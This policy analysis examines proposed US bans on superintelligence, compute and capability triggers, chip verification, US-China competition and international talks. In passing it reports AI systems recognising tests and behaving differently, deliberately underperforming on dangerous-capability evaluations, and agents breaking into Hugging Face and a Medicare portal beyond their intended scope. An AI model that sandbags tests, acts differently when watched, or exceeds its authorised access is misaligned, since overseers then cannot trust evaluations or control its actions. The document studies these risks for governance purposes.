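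Sanders wants an agreement with China mainly because of the worry that research would move abroad. He points out that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union's Mikhail Gorbachev. Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing, and that Amodei said a month later that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither man committed to a ban, or to taking any action while other countries continue.

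Underground research is less of a threat at first, because large data centres are hard to hide, but the threat would grow over time. If the cost of training a given model keeps falling as it did for GPT-2, a run that now fills a large data centre could one day fit in an ordinary building. A permanent ban would have to keep working even then.

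## Whether a law can define the systems it means to control

A ban, a speed limit and an approval rule must each define which systems they cover. The companies that signed the White House accord could leave this definition vague because misreading the accord carries no prison sentence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, so developers should be able to tell whether a model would be illegal before they build it. Legislators can write the definition by describing superintelligence in words, setting a computing threshold, or listing the abilities that worry them.

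### Superintelligence in words

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate testing bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, calls a system superintelligent only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
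- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks.

The word "match" extends the definition to AGI. An AGI that could run a long project would also have the first characteristic, and the last is so hedged that any system good at AI research might have it. The definition therefore probably covers ordinary AGI. It less clearly covers a 2026 model, because current models beat most people at programming and hacking but do poorly at tasks where success is vaguely defined, and the bill doesn't explain how to count domains. This uncertainty does little harm in S. 2938 because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. The Energy Department would only have to study the prospect of superintelligence and advise Congress, and compulsory testing depends on a separate compute threshold.

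The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act carries prison penalties that depend on its definition of superintelligence. The "match or exceed" wording in the early September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office was broader than the wording in S. 2938. The summary did not also require a system to be autonomous or able to modify itself, and its "broad range of domains or tasks" may be much less than "most". A prosecutor might have applied the summary's definition to GPT-6 Astra, given Greg Brockman's remark that Astra could count as AGI.

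The Act as introduced applies only to systems that exceed people across most domains, according to the sponsors' description in Common Dreams. Suppose officials divided intellectual work into 100 domains, and a model beat people in 40, equalled them in 20 and did worse in the other 40. The model would match or exceed people in most domains, but it would be legal under the introduced definition because it would exceed them in only 40. Few AGI systems would be legal, though, because AI ability is so uneven that a system good enough to equal people at nearly everything would probably beat them at most of it.

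Both versions also fail to specify which people AI should be compared with. Google DeepMind's most demanding form of AGI matches the top 1% of skilled adults, and OpenAI has written about AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI's help. A model could exceed the average adult across most domains years before it met either standard. The choice of domains matters just as much, since a model that excels at programming looks more general if officials count each programming language as a separate domain.

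The Act's alternative test avoids these comparisons by covering a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The early summary also included "undermining the U.S. government", which might have covered a model merely good at propaganda. The sponsors' later description, reposted by Orlando Advocate, mentions only overthrowing the government. This test is the closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but nobody can safely run it. Experts would have to infer the ability from lesser skills, such as hacking, and they disagree about how strongly those skills indicate it.

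The Act's list of precursor characteristics is the part most likely to cover a 2026 model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The sponsors' release supports this with the claim that AI models can hack into computers, create viruses never seen before and automate research to build smarter AI.

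The sponsors may intend something milder. According to Stan, their section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, so a company might be able to keep a model after repairing it. But Roll Call reports that Casar presented the provision as a ban. The sponsors could reduce the problem by specifying how much of an ability a system must have before the provision applies. For example, a law aimed at loss of control should not apply to a model that deceives people only by bluffing at poker.

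| Text | Ordinary AGI | A 2026 model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Probably covered | Doubtful | Study and advice to Congress |
| Ban Act, early September summary | Covered | Arguable for the strongest models | Ban |
| Ban Act as introduced, main definition | Covered if it beats people in most domains | Probably not covered | Ban |
| Ban Act as introduced, precursor list | Very likely covered | Covered on a broad reading | Ban, or possibly repair |

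### Counting operations

A compute threshold replaces the argument about intelligence with arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. Each weight takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure that Meta published.

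Officials can check the result against the hardware. If a developer runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed, the chips together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 69 days to train a model the size of Llama.

A developer chooses the model's size, the data and the chips before a training run begins, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The EU's AI Act relies on this by requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. S. 2938 also counts someone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a lawyer could argue that no duty begins until the run has passed that number.

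Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most models, because many companies no longer publish it. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives estimates for two smaller models it describes as near the 2025 frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

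| Model | Released | Training operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, appears in S. 2938 and in the California, New York and Illinois laws, and it applies mainly to the few companies at the frontier. The EU uses 10^25, which by mid-2025 covered more than 30 models by Epoch AI's count. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the Ban Act sets its pause at 10^25 operations or more, while Landes gives "more than" 10^25. The difference hardly matters, since no training run is likely to use exactly 10^25 operations. At that threshold, the pause would cover further training of a model like GPT-4,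 which OpenAI released in March 2023, but a company could legally train a new model like DeepSeek-R1.

### Why a fixed number loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that now needs C operations will need C/g^t after t years. For a capability that needs 10^25 operations today:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
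|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the middle rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would fall below the Ban Act's reported threshold in about two years and one month. At the fastest rate, it would do so in less than 16 months.

The rate is quite uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for hacking or biology could differ. Later work by Epoch AI, based on benchmark scores, found somewhat faster progress. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025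 that much of the gain appears only in large models, so developers working well below a threshold may benefit less than average.

As a rough check, the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in about seven years. That is a nearly 600-fold drop, or 2.5-fold a year, and cheaper chips account for part of it. But past rates may not continue. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold.

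A fixed computing threshold erodes as efficiency improves, because it becomes easier to build last year's models below it. This matters much less for a disclosure law than for a ban. A disclosure law mainly needs to identify the leading companies, which stay above the threshold because they keep using more computing. A ban has to stop anyone from building a certain capability, and each improvement in efficiency lets more people build it with too little computing to fall under the law. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because ordinary commercial models start to exceed it.

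### Computing after training

Developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 10% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Someone with enough chips to run those attempts can rely on the model to break in, even though its weights and the total computation used to train it haven't changed.

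S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run a model, but its threshold counts only what the developer used in training. Counting the operations used to run the model as well would not solve the problem, because the total would identify popular models better than dangerous ones. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. METR counted 1,200 agents on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. If that many agents the size of Llama each wrote a million tokens, they would use about 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of 10^25. A harmless chatbot of the same size would pass 10^25 after about 25 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

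Some laws cover computing that falls between training and use. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when it totals the computing used to train a model. European Commission guidance also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. Without such a rule, a company could use a huge model to generate training data for a small one and report only the computing used to train the small one.

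### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do. A law might restrict any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, or that completes software tasks above a certain length. This would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold missed, and would exempt a large model good only at translation. But it would depend on tests that are becoming too easy for the newest models.

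METR's time horizon shows how quickly this can happen. In spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, officials could not have told whether the model was legal. METR added longer tasks in November, but they have not solved the problem.

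Longer tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks first to establish how long each takes. A set of 100 tasks that each take a month (160 working hours), each done by three experts, would require 48,000 hours of skilled work and cost $4.8 million at $100 an hour. A small set of tasks would be cheaper but could not settle a legal dispute. If a model completed five out of ten tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

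Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. This matters if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test, as Anthropic's unreleased research model did when it stopped attacking a real target. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. S. 2938 lists hiding true capabilities as a form of "scheming behavior", but the department would still have to detect it.

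If a high score delays a release, a developer may have reason to miss an ability by testing with poor tools or giving up early. Government testers have less reason to do so, though they may know the model less well.

The result also comes late, because a model can't be tested until it exists. A company could therefore break a ban on developing superintelligence before any test revealed it. Officials could require tests at intervals during training, which would at least limit how far a model advanced between them. OpenAI's proposed use of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might give earlier warning. Before it finished training GPT-4, the company accurately predicted the model's perplexity using smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. But such a forecast wouldn't show whether the model could hack a hospital.

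### Automated research as a trigger

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, plans a ban based on what AI does in the laboratory. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Such a rule could apply before a dangerous model was finished, because officials would look at how a company made it.

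The law's effect would depend on how it defines "self-improving". Casar says the Ban Act targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. A company could escape that definition by having one employee approve each experiment. If any contribution by AI counted as self-improvement, the law would prohibit the way frontier developers already work. A threshold in between, such as AI making half of all research decisions, would require officials to agree on what a research decision is and how much each one matters.

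A law can also respond to what a system has already done. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". This describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But the definition also includes behaviour contrary to instructions, which would cover a chatbot that answered in English when asked for French. That breadth does no harm in S. 2938, which uses the term to collect data, but a law that used the same definition as grounds for shutting systems down would let officials stop almost any model.

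### Combined and adjustable triggers

Legislators can use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need restrictions. A low threshold is then tolerable, because a harmless model that exceeds it only has to be tested. The order of the conditions matters less than whether a model must meet both, because a law that covered only models that were both large and dangerous would miss an efficient model with dangerous abilities.

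The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the provider argue otherwise. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category based on its abilities, number of users and other evidence. This is probably the best design now in force, but the Commission has to notice the smaller model first, and the developer may have had no duty to report the size of the training run.

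The EU also lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. In California, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, which the legislature can accept or ignore. S. 2938 is much less flexible, because a new definition proposed by the energy secretary would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. With a threefold improvement each year, a two-year delay in Congress would leave the old threshold nine times too high for the capability it was meant to cover.

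Congress could instead schedule automatic cuts to the threshold, but the law would soon cover small laboratories. A threshold of 10^25 operations that fell by a factor of three every year would be about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years, and about 120 of the chips in the Llama example could perform that many in a month. MIRI's draft treaty would put some of this burden on smaller laboratories by initially banning training runs above 10^24 operations, on the grounds that nobody knows which scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The parties could change the limit later.

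Officials who can adjust a threshold could raise it to help a favoured company or lower it to burden a rival. A law could reduce that danger by requiring them to explain changes publicly, give notice and allow appeals, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

The right trigger also depends on the penalty. Landes warns that the ban's definition of superintelligence would have to survive constitutional scrutiny. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A published limit on the number of operations gives such notice. A company that exceeded it without permission would have a much weaker defence than one that unexpectedly built a system better than people in most domains. Congress could reserve prison for those who knowingly exceeded a compute limit or defied an order to stop, and let officials issue that order based on capability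 tests, which provide less certain evidence.

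## Whether compliance can be checked, and whether restraint would hand the lead to China

Once a limit on training operations is published, someone still has to check whether companies comply. A government can demand records from companies at home, question their employees and place evaluators inside them, but to check companies abroad it needs the other government's consent or good spies. Most of the argument is about China, the main rival to the United States in frontier AI.

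### Finding the chips

Most verification plans begin with hardware, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. How easily a foreign government could find those chips depends on the limit it wants to enforce. A secret run of 100 days would need roughly this much:

| Size of run | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $900 million |
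| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $90 million |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $9 million |

These figures assume chips like Nvidia's H100, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% of full speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling. The price of about $31,000 a chip comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty.

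The largest run would use as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes, so spies could look for it in power records and satellite images. The computers for the smallest run would fit inside an ordinary office building, so a low limit is much harder to enforce, though it leaves a wider safety margin.

Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by counting chips as factories make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading chips that American firms design, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. With permission, inspectors at a few plants could use existing technology to record where each new chip went.

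Chips already sold are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were like the H100, they would be enough for nearly five of the largest runs above. MIRI proposes that intelligence agencies and police search for such chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and inspections demanded by another country. Each method would miss some chips, and nobody could be sure how many were left.

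A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, half the distance light travels in that time. A chip registered in Singapore could not reply that fast to a server there if it were in Beijing, 4,500 kilometres away. The method works only if the owner can't copy the chip's secret key to another device, and it can't locate an unplugged chip.

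China might also refuse chips with such a feature. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Any device that reports on Chinese computing would probably need a design that Chinese engineers could examine.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to tell whether it is being used for training or for inference, which means running finished models. In the first stage of training, thousands of chips adjust the same set of weights and constantly exchange results. Inference can run on small groups of chips, with little communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within each group but only slow ones between groups, which would make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers.

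Reinforcement learning makes this distinction much less clear. Most of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers, and the weights change only between rounds of attempts. A company could disguise such a run as a month of heavy customer use. To detect it, inspectors would need to know whether the weights had changed or see what the model was working on.

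Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then recompute parts of the record to see whether they matched. If a fraction f of a country's chips had taken part in an undeclared run, a sample of n chips would include at least one of them with probability

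1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of chips would reveal a violation when inspected, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting it. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of chips, so the method could work even in a country with millions. But it covers only chips that inspectors know about, and engineers still have to build hardware that takes the fingerprints and resists tampering by its owner.

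At first, MIRI would give inspectors continuous physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant controls on the chips could allow more uses with fewer visits. A government could agree to physical access now, but companies would worry about theft. An inspector who can check a model's weights may also be able to copy them, and MIRI concedes that verification could leak sensitive information.

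### Watching the researchers

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips, so a limit on hardware weakens over time unless research slows too. Research is much harder to monitor than hardware, because a useful idea can begin on paper and small experiments need only a few chips.

Officials could keep track of the people instead, since few researchers have trained frontier models and anyone running a secret programme would want to hire some of them. Officials could interview these researchers regularly and watch for well-known ones who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. AI companies already keep so much research secret that a halt in publishing would be weaker evidence today.

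Whistleblowers may be the best defence against a well-hidden project, because they can report things that never show up in electricity records. They need a channel outside their own organisation and protection from retaliation. In a country without independent courts, that protection probably means asylum for them and their families. Automating research would weaken this safeguard, because a laboratory run largely by AI has fewer people who could report it.

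### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an executive council, which other states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Each country would also keep its own means of checking the other, so neither would have to trust the joint inspectors.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to do so in a monitored facility.

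At the speed assumed above, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations and five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24, so a single cluster would be an impractical way to break the ban. A hundred such clusters working together, with about $50 million worth of chips, could in theory reach 10^24 in 18 days. Slow internet connections between them would make this inefficient, though engineers keep getting better at training across distant sites. The rule on clusters would therefore need a register of individual chips to back it up.

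The research restrictions would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI describes them as narrow but expects they might have to cover more kinds of research later. They are the weakest part of the plan, because a government could not easily prove that its scientists had stopped thinking about a banned topic. They could still slow forbidden research, because scientists would find it harder to recruit colleagues or test ideas on a large scale.

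A country that refused to join or broke the rules would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt that country's development of superintelligence, so the agreement would depend on a willingness to use sabotage or force as a last resort.

MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new AI methods could make it less effective. It also admits that people would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its technological lead, and some governments might abuse their new powers. It says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A staged version would start with smaller steps, but waiting would make a later agreement harder to verify, because there would be more chips with more owners.

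Governments could also negotiate a looser limit, such as a cap at 10^26 operations. This would be far easier to police, since a violator would need a large data centre, but it would offer less protection against superintelligence.

### What a country would lose by stopping alone

Very capable AI could help a state design weapons, break into its enemies' computers and speed up its economy. If the United States stopped developing it and China did not, China might gain a lead that the United States could not close. American negotiators would also have less to offer in any later talks. This argument applies even if China is not unusually hostile, because most governments would rather have such power than face a rival that has it.

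MIRI largely agrees about a country acting alone. It estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both countries stopped, a company somewhere else might reach the same point in a couple of years, so they would have to get every other country to join them.

The argument that restraint would hand the lead to China is weaker against a ban on superintelligence if, as ControlAI contends, nobody could control such a system. Supporters of racing therefore have to believe that the winner could control a superintelligence, or that the race will produce useful weaker systems and stop before anyone builds one.

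### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Many of China's leading models have public weights, so seven months is also a rough estimate of how long it takes for a new ability to become available to anyone with enough chips.

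A lead of seven months allows some restraint but not much. If only American companies had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, and each wait delayed them by the full 90 days, the lead would disappear with the third model. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the lead would last through 15 models. The real loss would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

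Neither government knows the true gap. Epoch compared released models, but American companies have held back some of their strongest ones, which would make their lead longer than it looks. Theft could also end the lead suddenly, so an American company worried about China might protect its lead better by spending a month on security than by finishing its next model a month earlier.

China's main shortage is chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers used up most of Chinese developers' computing power.

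Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best China can buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his own government's policy, and the lack of orders could also mean that Beijing had told companies to buy Chinese chips.

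Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close that route by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. It supplies many of the minerals that American manufacturers need, so the dispute could quickly spread beyond chips.

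Export controls help preserve the lead that would let the United States pause briefly without falling behind China. But they also push China to make chips in its own factories, where no foreign inspector could count them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has made a similar point, saying that if Americans don't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". The longer China spends building a separate supply, the more any future agreement will depend on access to Chinese factories.

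### What Chinese officials say they want

On a visit to the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two months earlier, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also offered to help developing countries build up their AI and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

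China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. He criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and called for open-source models.

These statements are strong evidence that China is willing to discuss safety, but they don't show that it would accept a limit on its own companies. The Chinese government has commercial and diplomatic reasons to support cheap, open models, which spread Chinese technology and build goodwill abroad. Open models would also complicate any treaty, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

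### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on deterrence than on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described what they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then hack the training run to corrupt it, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack one another because each could destroy the other in return.

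This approach requires no signed agreement and very little trust. The threat is credible because data centres are fragile. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI risks, describes an attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

But a dangerous training run may be harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because it can look like an ordinary training run. A government could start a war over a commercial product if it acted on a false alarm, or act too late if it waited for proof. Attacks would also only delay a project, since its staff could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. To know when to strike, each side would need much the same information as a treaty inspector, including where the other's chips were and what they were being used for. Hendrycks,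 Schmidt and Wang accept part of this point and suggest that more openness would make the balance safer.

Wang now runs AI at Meta. On 22 November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, each side in this balance would have to stop its own laboratories as well as its rival's.

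### A project run by the government

A government could also take over frontier development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. She notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to claim so much computing power that private companies could not train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

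A single project would have no domestic competitors, so its leaders could pause without losing the market to another American company. The government could also protect it better than a company could. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

Her safety features would give people inside the project several ways to slow it down:

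- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or give an existing one more access.
- Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.
- Either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.
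- A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and auditors would examine how the project handled its risks.
- An employee who objected could do so anonymously through a representative, in a process that had to resolve the complaint as well as record it.

She suggests a system for urgent warnings like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw an alarm about their agents and decided to carry on. Speed alone would not have helped in that case, but a rule that sent the alarm straight to an independent board might have.

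The greatest danger is that the project succeeds and a few people control it. Taking or keeping power illegally usually requires soldiers and officials to obey, and some refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would need far fewer of them. Gladstone AI also warned about the power a superintelligence project would concentrate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a plan for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project, but it would be useful only if the people carrying it out don't answer to the person grabbing power. The board would need members whom the president couldn't dismiss at will and whom Congress and the courts would back in a crisis.

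A government project could also provoke the conflict it was meant to win, since China would have good reason to fear it and perhaps to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the United States would need a way to use its advantage without violence or ending its rivals' sovereignty. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy, so she wants it to develop verification technology from the start. This is sensible whatever one thinks of the project, because a treaty or a policy of deterrence would need the same tools.

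### The United Nations in September

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They ask companies for independent evaluation and compulsory tests before release, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international inspectorate in 2023.

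The 22 political leaders who endorsed the Call include those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Without the United States and China, the signatories could set conditions for selling AI in their own countries, but they couldn't inspect most of the places where companies build it.

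Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Dario Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that such worries were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Council can't impose anything that the United States or China opposes, because both can veto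 its resolutions.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made a little more progress. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials held the countries' first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to continue the talks by November.

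Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other, since the victim might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack. But each government would decide what to report. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took almost a month to tell Australia, a friendly country, about it.

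Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, KJZZ reports. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent described one specific result, that people must be involved in any major military action and AI must not take such action by itself. That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the summit includes the result Bessent described, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.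 Compliance would be harder to check than with a limit on chips, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems willing to make arrangements with China that he would not accept from the United Nations. MIRI's plan also begins with the United States and China, but nothing the two countries have announced would limit training, register chips or admit inspectors.

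### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, agree on AI safeguards at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

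IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: people would stay in control of AI systems, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check how companies manage the risks, and the public would share in the benefits. The institute also plans to publish draft technical standards for governments to discuss. None of these measures would limit how capable AI becomes, which may make them easier for Washington to accept.

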